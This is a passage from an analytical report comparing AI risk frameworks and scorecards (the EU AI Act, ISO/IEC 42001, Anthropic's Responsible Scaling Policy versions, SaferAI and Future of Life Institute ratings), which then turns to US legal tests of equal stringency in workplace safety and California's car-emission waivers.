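The table above is a small crosswalk, which matches the provisions of one framework with those of another. Consultants and standards bodies have produced many, and NIST has published its own. Dhiman argues that crosswalks often make frameworks seem largely interchangeable once matched, but that NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act are not, because they have different subjects.

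Requirements that a crosswalk matches can still call for different evidence. A crosswalk will pair Article 14 of the EU Act, on human oversight, with the oversight controls in ISO/IEC 42001. A hospital could satisfy those controls with a policy that staff must supervise its AI tools, but Article 14 concerns the design of a particular system. In one of Dhiman's examples, a system decides which scans a radiologist should look at first, and its provider has to document how the radiologist remains the decision-maker. The hospital's general policy doesn't prove that. One article may also correspond to several controls, and one control to several articles, so a table with one match per row leaves out part of the relationship.

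The frameworks define risk differently. The EU Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which includes good effects as well as bad ones and can include a threat to the organization's own plans. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organizations to consider consequences for individuals and societies, but each organization weighs those consequences against criteria it has set itself.

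In a brief for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on the Act's standards, Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues explain that the Act reserves its high-risk category for systems that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. International standards, by contrast, have typically given priority to the goals of the organizations that use AI, according to BABL AI's summary of the brief, *EU Advances Harmonized Standards for AI Act Implementation to Prioritize Public Safety*.

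The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act says that ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company set up an AI management system, but that the standard's goals and definitions "are not aligned" with the quality management system the Act requires. European standards bodies are writing their own documents to fill such gaps, including prEN 18228, a draft standard on AI risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported in February 2026 that the draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people.

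Applying two frameworks to the same system can also produce different verdicts that are both correct. Under the EU Act, credit scoring is high-risk because it is on a list. A bank that follows NIST's framework may measure its own credit model, reduce the errors and find that only a modest risk remains. Dhiman recommends that the bank record both verdicts rather than average them. If the bank used its favorable measurement to decide the legal classification, it would neglect duties that the Act imposes regardless of the measurement. He calls treating a voluntary certificate as proof of legal compliance "a category error with liability consequences".

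Crosswalks are still useful, and Dhiman builds one himself. He divides the three frameworks into eight areas, such as data governance, human oversight and security, and finds that all three call for risk management throughout a system's life, documentation, human oversight and attention to suppliers. A bank could test its credit model for bias once and use the same report for its certification auditor, its own risk managers and an EU authority. This should save work, although nobody has yet measured how much. Dhiman proposes a trial that would count duplicated controls and missed gaps in real companies.

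A blank cell in a crosswalk is more useful for comparing stringency than a full one. It is strong evidence that the framework with the gap is not at least as stringent as the other, and the assessor only has to check that the missing duty doesn't appear under another heading, like the decision log in the earlier example. When a cell is full, both frameworks deal with the topic, but the assessor still has to compare the wording, the timing, what is regulated and the proof required before concluding that one is at least as strict there.

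A crosswalk can also support substitution on a single duty, because two frameworks that are incomparable as a whole may be easy to rank on one duty. Colorado's legislature could have accepted ISO/IEC 42001 for the risk program alone and kept its own rules on notice, appeals and reporting. California does something similar when it accepts a federal document for incident reports and leaves a developer's other duties in place.

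### Two versions of Anthropic's policy

Frameworks written by different drafters with different aims are hard to compare. Comparing successive versions of one company's policy should be easier, and sometimes is. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, credit Anthropic with publishing the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes at least two pairs of versions that can be ranked. Version 2.1 explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves that one security level had to stop, whereas version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. That was the only substantive change, so version 2.1 dominates version 2.2. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's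 governance, request external reviews and approve the reviewers, and required that it be briefed regularly. Version 3.2 appears to have loosened no requirements, so it dominates version 3.1.

Small revisions can produce incomparable versions too. In July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework began to require the company to disclose each redaction in a published risk report. But it also required the company to share the unredacted text with only at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

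The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had matched dangerous capabilities with required safeguards. For instance, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3, a set of protections against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not do so immediately, it had to use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that either, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). It also had to pause the training of any comparable or stronger model until the security was in place.

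Version 3.0 removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if careful companies stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table compares version 2.2 with the latest version, 3.4.

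| Point | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Restrict deployment and pause training if safeguards fall short | No general commitment; delays only in certain situations involving competitors | 2.2 |
| Security against theft by states | Required once AI dramatically speeds up AI research | A recommendation to the industry | 2.2 |
| Argument that risks from misaligned models are acceptable | Required once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A recommendation to the industry, at a higher threshold for AI research | 2.2 |
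| Existing biological-weapon protections | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better | About equal |
| Risk reports | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards at deployment | A report on overall risk every three to six months, including some internal models | 3.4 |
| External review | Expert input and a yearly check of procedure | The yearly check, plus a public review of risk reports in some cases | 3.4 |
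| Roadmap | Plans for assessments and safeguards | Public safety goals with progress updates, though not hard commitments | 3.4 |

The versions are incomparable under the formal definition. A company could follow version 3.4 and keep training a model when version 2.2 would have required it to pause. Another company could pause whenever version 2.2 required it but violate version 3.4 by never publishing a report on overall risk.

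Even single rows in the table need careful reading. For the most serious level of AI-driven research, version 2.2 set the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective computing power, a measure that combines hardware and better methods, in one year. Anthropic estimated that this measure had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so the threshold represented two years of growth (35²) in one. Version 3.4 still requires the rate of progress to double, but relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. The acceleration must also seem likely to continue. If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, and AI brings it back to normal, then AI has doubled the rate, but Anthropic has clarified that this would not cross the threshold.

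People who think the new policy is weaker point mainly to the loss of the promise to pause. Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, write that dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause attracts scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and a company that instead publishes a report admitting to high risk and carries on will probably attract less. Williams and Freund also report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Much of what replaces the pause depends on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets the goals and judges its own progress.

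The old commitment was also weaker than it looked. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Their initially negative view became more positive, largely because of the risk reports and the roadmap. They weighed the gains against the losses, which a requirement-by-requirement comparison does not do.

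Another argument for the rewrite is that burdensome consequences gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. Defenders of the rewrite can cite this as evidence that the old threshold was unworkable, while critics can answer that Anthropic removed the threshold just as its models were approaching it.

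The new mechanisms have produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match the combined efforts of the outsiders it rewards for doing so through its bug bounty. Anthropic reported that it had met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its own results with the bounty's. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had published the goal and the test in advance.

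External review has gone further. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out a chain of claims about why its models are unlikely to cause catastrophe and lists ways the argument could be wrong. METR, an independent evaluation group, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative.

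Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models and did not consider its newest released model to have crossed the threshold. Under version 2.2, meeting the older threshold would have required security against theft by states. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, monitor its internal AI development and publish its findings subject to outside review. The rule requiring a full external review applies to reports on a model that crosses the threshold, so a forecast about future models may not trigger it.

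Anthropic's conduct has also gone beyond the policy's text. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a voluntary commitment to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, which version 3.4 does not require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is narrower than the old commitment, which also covered training. But it came nine months after Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and someone comparing only the texts of the two versions would have had little reason to expect it.

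## Scoring frameworks on a common scale

A score can rank two frameworks even when each is stricter than the other on some point. An assessor chooses criteria, grades each framework on each criterion, gives each criterion a weight, and adds up the weighted grades. If a framework's grades are *g*₁ to *g*ₙ and the weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ sum to 1, its score is *w*₁*g*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ.

In the earlier example, framework A requires a yearly audit and publication of the results, while framework B requires two audits a year but no publication. An assessor might give A 50 points for audits and 100 for publication, and give B 100 for audits and 0 for publication. With equal weights, A scores 75 and B scores 50, but nothing in either framework determines what the weights should be. If audits have weight *w* and publication has weight 1 − *w*, A scores 100 − 50*w* and B scores 100*w*. B therefore ranks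 first when *w* is above two thirds, which means the assessor thinks audits matter more than twice as much as publication.

### Twelve company frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has probably done the most detailed scoring of AI risk frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it accepts and which measurements would trigger action. Risk treatment covers its safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks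 them and what the company discloses.

Each criterion has a checklist and is graded 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% means the framework never mentions the topic and 100% means it makes an exemplary commitment. "We may consider" earns less than "we will", so the grades partly measure how binding the wording is. Some criteria also allow different ways of reaching the same goal. For example, a company that does not run robust evaluations itself can get full marks by commissioning outsiders to run them. An assessor who only matches requirements one by one can miss such substitutes.

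One researcher graded the first three dimensions, another graded governance, and two more checked the grades for consistency between companies. Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 grades.

Overall scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. No company reaches 50% in any dimension. Most score zero for involving internal auditors, and none scores above 10% for setting a numerical limit on how often its safeguards against misuse may fail, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed. The low scores partly reflect the choice of benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational because AI companies have had far less time to develop these practices than airlines or nuclear operators. They also calculated the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best grade among the 12 on each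 criterion, which is 51% in their summary and 54% in their results section. The higher figure fits the definition better, because the lower one seems to use OpenAI's own score of 28% for risk analysis instead of combining the best grades from all 12 companies.

Stelling and colleagues graded whether each framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, so a score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic has removed a third of its risk or is twice as careful as a company with 17%. A company can get a high grade for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything, or for promising an outside audit even if the auditors lack expertise. They also graded only the frameworks, so a company with strong unwritten practices scores badly, while one that breaks its promises may score well. xAI's framework, for instance, committed it to share evaluation results,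 but it released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores also don't establish whether higher-scoring companies cause less harm.

The grading also takes judgment, because the difference between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not sharp. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable graders could disagree.

Another difficulty is that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. It doesn't show that they favored G42, since a company that takes SaferAI's advice will tend to write what SaferAI looks for. But for the same reason, G42's score may reflect how closely its framework matches SaferAI's idea of good risk management more than how much it demands of G42.

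### What the weights decide

Readers can use the dimension scores to calculate how much of the ranking depends on the weights. Stelling and colleagues did not publish this calculation.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
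| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

Twelve companies make 66 pairs. In 33 of them, one company dominates the other across the four dimensions, though four of these pairs have a tie in one dimension. No choice of weights for the dimensions can put the dominated company ahead. The other 33 pairs are incomparable, meaning that which company ranks higher depends on the weights.

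If the companies' positions in the four dimensions were unrelated, one company would dominate the other in only about 8 of the 66 pairs, a quarter of the actual number.

This is dominance between averages, which can hide differences on single criteria. OpenAI scores higher than Google DeepMind in every dimension, but Google DeepMind gets 75% for stating how well it will protect models from theft at each level of danger, and OpenAI gets 10%. Using all 65 criteria instead of four dimensions could not order more pairs and would almost certainly order fewer. The number of ordered pairs is also sensitive to small errors. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 27% for risk analysis in their table but 30% in the text. With 30%, Meta would pass OpenAI on risk analysis, and the two would become incomparable.

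The top of the table is one of the pairs that the weights decide. Anthropic's four scores add up to 137 and OpenAI's to 133, so with equal weights they average 34.25% and 33.25%. Anthropic owes this lead to governance, where it is 14 points ahead. On the other three dimensions, its average is 29.33% and OpenAI's is 32.67%, so OpenAI is ahead by 10/3 points. Let governance have weight *w* and let the other three share the rest equally. The two companies tie when

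14*w* = (10/3)(1 − *w*)

which gives *w* = 10/52, or about 19.2%. Below that weight OpenAI leads. At 15%, for example, OpenAI scores 33.0% and Anthropic 32.3%.

Equal weights are a choice, and other weights are defensible. Someone might give governance 15%, arguing that committees and reporting lines matter only because they lead to better safeguards, which the treatment dimension already counts. Someone else might argue that safeguards change with each model and that the people who can block a release matter most. They would give governance more than 25%, which would widen Anthropic's lead.

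Other companies' ranks change more when the weights change. Meta would come second if all the weight were on risk analysis and ninth if it were all on governance.

Adding the dimension scores together is itself questionable, because it lets a company make up for weakness in one dimension with strength in another. xAI and NVIDIA both score 16% overall, but xAI gets 22% for identifying risks and 5% for treating them, while NVIDIA gets 14% for each. Identifying a risk is of little use if the company does nothing about it, so an assessor might prefer to judge each company by its weakest dimension. By that rule, NVIDIA, whose lowest score is 11%, ranks above xAI, whose lowest is 5%. OpenAI comes first with 28%, ahead of Anthropic with 21%.

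A single grade can matter as much as the weights of whole dimensions. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), part of a July 2025 scoring sheet that uses the same four dimensions, lists a weight for each criterion. How well a framework covers the known risks counts for half of a category that makes up 40% of a dimension worth 25%, or 5% of the total. Having an executive risk officer counts for less than 1% in the institute's companion sheet, *Risk Governance* (2025). If these weights still apply, raising a company's grade for known risks by one step, from 50% to 75%, adds 1.25 points to its total, which is more than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

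Grading also seems to have become stricter. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), from the same July set, OpenAI scored 34% for risk analysis and Meta scored 36%. Stelling and colleagues later gave them 28% and 27%, which reverses their order, and scored the other three companies on the July sheet 5 to 10 points lower. Some of the companies had changed their frameworks in the meantime, but OpenAI's dates from April 2025, so unless the July graders used an older version, they graded the same document more generously.

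### Disagreement between raters

Stelling and colleagues scored Meta just above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each assessment counts. Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios and makes firmer commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's often uses phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also considers what companies do beyond their frameworks. Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic 14% and Meta 0%. For sharing information about risks, he gave Google DeepMind 13% and Meta 0%.

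The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) also puts Google DeepMind well ahead. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, from harms that have already occurred to plans for controlling much more capable systems. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give letter grades, though not every expert grades every domain. The institute converts the grades to numbers on the American university scale (A is 4, F is 0), averages them within each domain, and then averages the domain scores.

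| Company | Overall | Overall score | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D+ | D |

The other four companies are Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. They have no published framework, and all score below 1 overall.

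Google DeepMind's grade is higher than Meta's in all six domains, so no weighting of the domains could put Meta ahead. SaferAI's ranking and the panel's are therefore each robust to the choice of weights in places where they contradict each other, or at least where one would match the other only under particular weights.

A study of corporate sustainability ratings offers a way to separate the causes of such disagreements. Investors use these ratings to judge companies' environmental, social and governance records, but the raters often disagree. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six raters and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings. They divided the disagreement into differences in which topics raters include (scope), how they judge the same topic (measurement) and how much importance they give each topic (weights). Measurement accounted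 for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%. They also found that a rater who thought well of a company overall tended to grade it well on individual topics.

Scope probably explains most of the gap between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. It can't explain as much in the index's domain for safety frameworks, because the Future of Life Institute took the four indicators and the evidence there from SaferAI and left only the grading to its panel. The panel still put Google DeepMind above Meta, the reverse of SaferAI's order, possibly because of how it weighted the dimensions. In SaferAI's scores, Google DeepMind leads Meta only in risk treatment, but it would pass Meta overall if risk treatment had a weight above 10/31 (about 32%) and the other dimensions shared the rest equally. Each panelist could choose their own weights, so some may have given risk treatment more weight.

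The December 2025 grades are harder to explain that way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Google DeepMind and OpenAI the same grade for their frameworks, a C+, but SaferAI scored OpenAI at least 7 points higher in all four dimensions, so no weighting of those scores produces a tie. Letter grades could hide a small gap, but it seems more likely that the panelists read the same commitments differently or let their general opinion of the companies affect the grade.

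The raters agree on a good deal. Five companies with published frameworks appear in both SaferAI's ranking and the index, which makes ten pairs to compare. On the July 2026 grades for safety frameworks, the two rankings differ on only one pair, Meta and Google DeepMind.

### Ratings of documents that have changed

Most of these ratings describe documents that companies have since replaced. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and note that version 3 came out after they had finished. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta published a second version of its framework, under a new name, on 7 April 2026, and Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April. OpenAI's framework from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025 were still current on 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. AI Lab Watch's ratings date from September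 2025. Even the July index is based on version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the company is now on version 3.4. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

A framework's grade can rise even when a new version weakens a commitment. Anthropic's average grade for its framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, although one member of the institute's panel wrote that the company's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel praised the framework's detailed thresholds and its provisions for outside review. The rise may also be partly due to a second Anthropic document that the panel could consider, on compliance with the new laws.

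xAI's grade fell from D+ to D in the same period, although its framework had not changed since August 2025. The panel had gained a member, and standards may have risen as other companies improved, even though the institute asks its experts to grade against absolute standards. A reader can't tell which, because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

Letter grades can also make small changes look larger than they are. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, and its grade in the main table dropped from C+ to C, although the text of the same edition still lists the grade as C+.

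### Scores for environmental rules

Economists have tried for decades to measure the stringency of environmental policy. This is easier in one respect than ranking AI frameworks, because many environmental rules contain numbers. *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries* (Kruse, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2022) describes the current index used by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The index covers 40 countries from 1990 to 2020 and includes 13 policy instruments, such as carbon taxes, limits on sulphur emissions from power plants and public spending on clean-energy research. It grades each instrument from 0, if a country doesn't have it, to 6. The instruments are divided into three groups, each of which counts for a third of the total.

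A carbon tax of $50 a ton is clearly stricter than one of $20. But an index that combines carbon taxes with sulphur limits also requires a decision about how much a higher tax counts relative to a tighter limit, which can't be read off the tax rates and limits themselves. A country with a high tax and lax limits can get the same total as one with no tax and strict limits. Anyone scoring AI frameworks faces the same weighting problem, and must first turn the frameworks' text into numbers.

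Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, call this problem multidimensionality and describe three others, including industrial composition. A country that mainly produces steel will spend more on controlling pollution than a country that mainly provides banking services under the same rules, so spending is a poor measure of how strict the rules are. The same would be true of AI frameworks, since following the same text costs more for a company that builds the most capable models.

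The age of equipment also makes stringency hard to score. Environmental rules are often stricter for new plants than for existing ones, so a single figure for a country's stringency describes neither set of rules, and a strict rule for new plants can encourage companies to keep old ones running. An AI framework that applied only to new models would raise the same difficulty.

The last is simultaneity, where cause and effect run in both directions. A city may adopt strict rules because its air is bad, so strict rules and dirty air can appear together even if the rules work. Similarly, the companies with the most dangerous models may have the most reason to write detailed frameworks. If those companies also had the most incidents, that would not show that detailed frameworks were useless.

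### Uses of a score

One argument for scoring is that people have to compare frameworks anyway. A regulator, an investor or a large customer who has to choose between two incomparable frameworks will weigh them somehow, perhaps by the company's reputation. With a published score, readers can at least see how the weighing was done. Anyone who thinks 25% is too much weight for governance can change it and see how the scores change, as in the calculation for Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers can also check a grade against the quotation behind it and dispute the grade. They can do less of this with the AI Safety Index. They can reweight its six domains but not the indicators within a domain, because its experts did not use fixed weights.

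Scores can also show what a ranking leaves out. The best grade on each criterion shows that at least one company was willing to make that commitment, which makes it harder for the others to call it impractical. The gap between the best commitments and the median is largest in governance, where a company that copied the best commitments among the 12 would score 75%, while the median is 20%. Stelling and colleagues add that a series of scores can show when a company weakens its framework. This works only if the graders apply the same standard each time, and the lower grades for risk analysis after July 2025 suggest this is difficult.

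These uses don't depend on whether Anthropic is one point better than OpenAI. But under a statute that accepted frameworks "equivalent to or more stringent than" its own requirements, a company could gain or lose a legal protection over one point. An official could score the statute and the outside framework on the same criteria and accept the framework if its total was at least as high. The statute would have to supply the criteria and weights, because an official's choice of them could decide the result, but none of the laws with such a test supplies them.

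The Future of Life Institute shows its experts, as background, how the indicators relate to the EU code of practice and to the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but it does not use the legal provisions as a grading scale. Stelling and colleagues suggest that future work could adapt their criteria to the EU code to help assess compliance.

A legislature that wanted to use scores would also have to limit which duties companies could trade away. Suppose Colorado's attorney general had scored frameworks against the state's 2024 Act and given the duty to report discrimination a weight of 5%. A framework without that duty would have lost five points, but it could have made them up with more thorough documentation and been accepted even though nobody had to report discrimination. The legislature could prevent this by requiring a minimum grade on each essential duty and using the score only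 to decide the rest. Colorado's clause for banks, which set fixed conditions on audits and discrimination, already worked somewhat like this.

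## Tests of equal strictness in workplace and environmental law

American officials have compared one set of rules with another since the late 1960s, usually because a state wanted to apply its own rules in place of federal ones. Four of their legal tests resemble the AI clauses. Officials compare the effectiveness of whole programs in workplace safety, the combined effect of several limits for car emissions, the parts of a single rule for toxic air pollution, and individual legal provisions for health privacy.

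### Workplace safety programs

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave a federal agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the job of setting and enforcing safety standards. A state can do this work itself and receive federal grants for up to half the cost. Section 18 of the Act requires the state's standards and enforcement to be "at least as effective in providing safe and healthful employment" as the federal ones.

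The Act doesn't define "effective", though the phrase suggests a test of results, such as injuries and deaths. In a rule on changes to state programs, OSHA (2002) declined to define the phrase because it considered guidance neither practicable nor advisable. It expected each state to demonstrate that its standards and procedures met the test. To reject them, OSHA had to start formal proceedings, in which it carried the burden of proof.

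In practice, OSHA approved state programs by checking that each state had suitable legislation, procedures for enforcement and appeals, and enough competent staff.

In 2011, the Labor Department's Office of Inspector General examined whether the 27 state workplace safety programs were at least as effective as the federal program. Its report, *OSHA Has Not Determined If State OSH Programs Are at Least as Effective*, found that OSHA had no method for answering the question. OSHA counted inspections, violations, penalties and the days states took to respond to complaints, but had not given the states evidence that these activities made workplaces safer. It had not measured the effect of its own enforcement either, so the states had no federal result to match.

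OSHA's manual had an easier test, under which a state program counted as at least as effective if it was making reasonable progress toward its own performance goals and fulfilling its mandated duties. Like ISO/IEC 42001's definition of effectiveness, this test is easier to pass with modest goals.

The federal program also kept changing. OSHA officials told the auditors that states had to respond whenever OSHA introduced a new standard, policy or enforcement campaign, and state administrators complained of a "moving target". In the auditors' survey, 19 of the 27 programs objected that OSHA did not define effectiveness, and 17 said the activities OSHA required added little or nothing.

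Nevada's program had prompted the audit. It received favorable federal reports in 2008 while the press was criticizing its handling of 25 deaths. After complaints and pressure from Congress, OSHA sent reviewers to Nevada in 2009, who found serious problems with how the program operated. OSHA then reviewed 25 other state programs on site and made more than 650 recommendations.

The Inspector General recommended that OSHA define effectiveness by its impact on safety, find ways to measure that impact, measure the federal program first, and compare the states with it. OSHA agreed with the intent but objected to relying on results alone. The Act also requires states to take steps such as protecting whistleblowers and citing hazards, and injury rates do not show whether they do. OSHA added that Nevada would have kept its good rating if injury, illness and death rates had been the only measure.

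Nevada is a good argument against using injury rates alone, but it doesn't show that inspection counts predict injuries better. The available rates were also poor evidence, because injury figures were missing for ten states under federal enforcement, and deaths can fall because a slower economy leaves fewer people at work. The Inspector General accepted that OSHA should use both kinds of measure.

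Two years later, Claims Journal (2013) reported that OSHA's revised measures still mostly counted outputs, such as the average number of violations per inspection. The lack of evidence also made it harder for OSHA to persuade the states. Only two state programs raised their penalties in fiscal year 2011 as OSHA had recommended, and state representatives said OSHA could not show that higher penalties deterred employers better.

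The legal test was still in place in December 2024, when the approval rules in OSHA's *29 CFR 1902* referred to state standards that are "at least as effective". It is unclear whether OSHA has found a way to measure this since 2013.

### California's car emission standards

The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars. California is the exception because it regulated car emissions before the federal government did. Since 1967 it has been able to request a waiver, now from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

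At first California's standards had to be at least as strict as the federal ones in every respect, which is the strict comparison described earlier. As the D.C. Circuit explained in *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979), any car that met California's standards therefore met the federal ones too.

By 1977 that test had become an obstacle for California. The state considered nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, a more urgent problem than carbon monoxide, but carmakers might not have had the technology to meet both California's desired nitrogen oxide limit and the federal carbon monoxide limit. Congress therefore changed the test so that California's standards had to be "in the aggregate, at least as protective of public health and welfare" as the federal ones. California could then relax its carbon monoxide limit in order to tighten its nitrogen oxide limit.

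For 1983 and later models, California planned to allow 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, against a federal limit of 1.0, and 7.0 grams of carbon monoxide, against a federal limit of 3.4. California's limit was stricter for nitrogen oxides, and the federal limit was stricter for carbon monoxide. Adding up the grams doesn't settle which pair of limits is stricter, because it treats a gram of each gas as equally harmful. On that basis, California's total of 7.4 grams would be weaker than the federal total of 4.4.

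The comparison needs weights. California's limits allowed 0.6 grams less nitrogen oxides per mile and 3.6 grams more carbon monoxide. If harm rises in proportion to emissions and nothing else differs, California's pair is at least as protective when

0.6*h*ₙ ≥ 3.6*h*𝒸

where *h*ₙ is the harm from a gram of nitrogen oxides and *h*𝒸 the harm from a gram of carbon monoxide. A gram of nitrogen oxides must therefore do at least six times as much harm.

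Congress left the judgment to California instead of setting such a ratio. California has to make a finding, but it doesn't have to persuade EPA that the finding is the best one. EPA must grant the waiver unless the finding is "arbitrary and capricious", the state does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or the standards conflict with federal requirements on feasibility and certification. The House committee wanted EPA to refuse only on clear and compelling evidence that California had weighed the pollutants unreasonably, given the state's air, landscape and climate.

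Congress also kept a rule that California's standards count as protective enough if each one is at least as stringent as the comparable federal standard. In that case, nobody has to weigh one pollutant against another.

The weights may not hold elsewhere. Ford wanted to sell cars built to California's standards throughout the country, and submitted data indicating that they would be cleaner overall, cheaper and more fuel-efficient than cars built to the federal standards. The D.C. Circuit refused to allow this, because California had judged the tradeoff for its own air and nobody was required to check whether it would protect people in other states. Judge MacKinnon dissented, arguing that cars meeting standards protective enough in the aggregate for California should also count as compliant elsewhere. States with poor air quality can adopt California's standards, but a carmaker can't make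 that choice for them.

For almost half a century, the test allowed California to set its own standards. According to *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, EPA granted more than 100 waivers and denied only one in full. By May 2025, 17 other states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards.

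Congress then overturned three waivers under a different law, the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate act by a simple majority. EPA had reclassified the waivers as "rules" in February 2025 so that Congress could use the act. The waivers covered sales of cleaner cars, sales of cleaner trucks, and nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy vehicles. President Trump signed the repeals on 12 June 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*.

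That case is still pending. At a February 2026 hearing on the government's request to dismiss it, the judge said some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge" because of an earlier appeals court ruling, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. In July the Ninth Circuit allowed groups representing carmakers and dealers to join the case, but it did not rule on the repeals.

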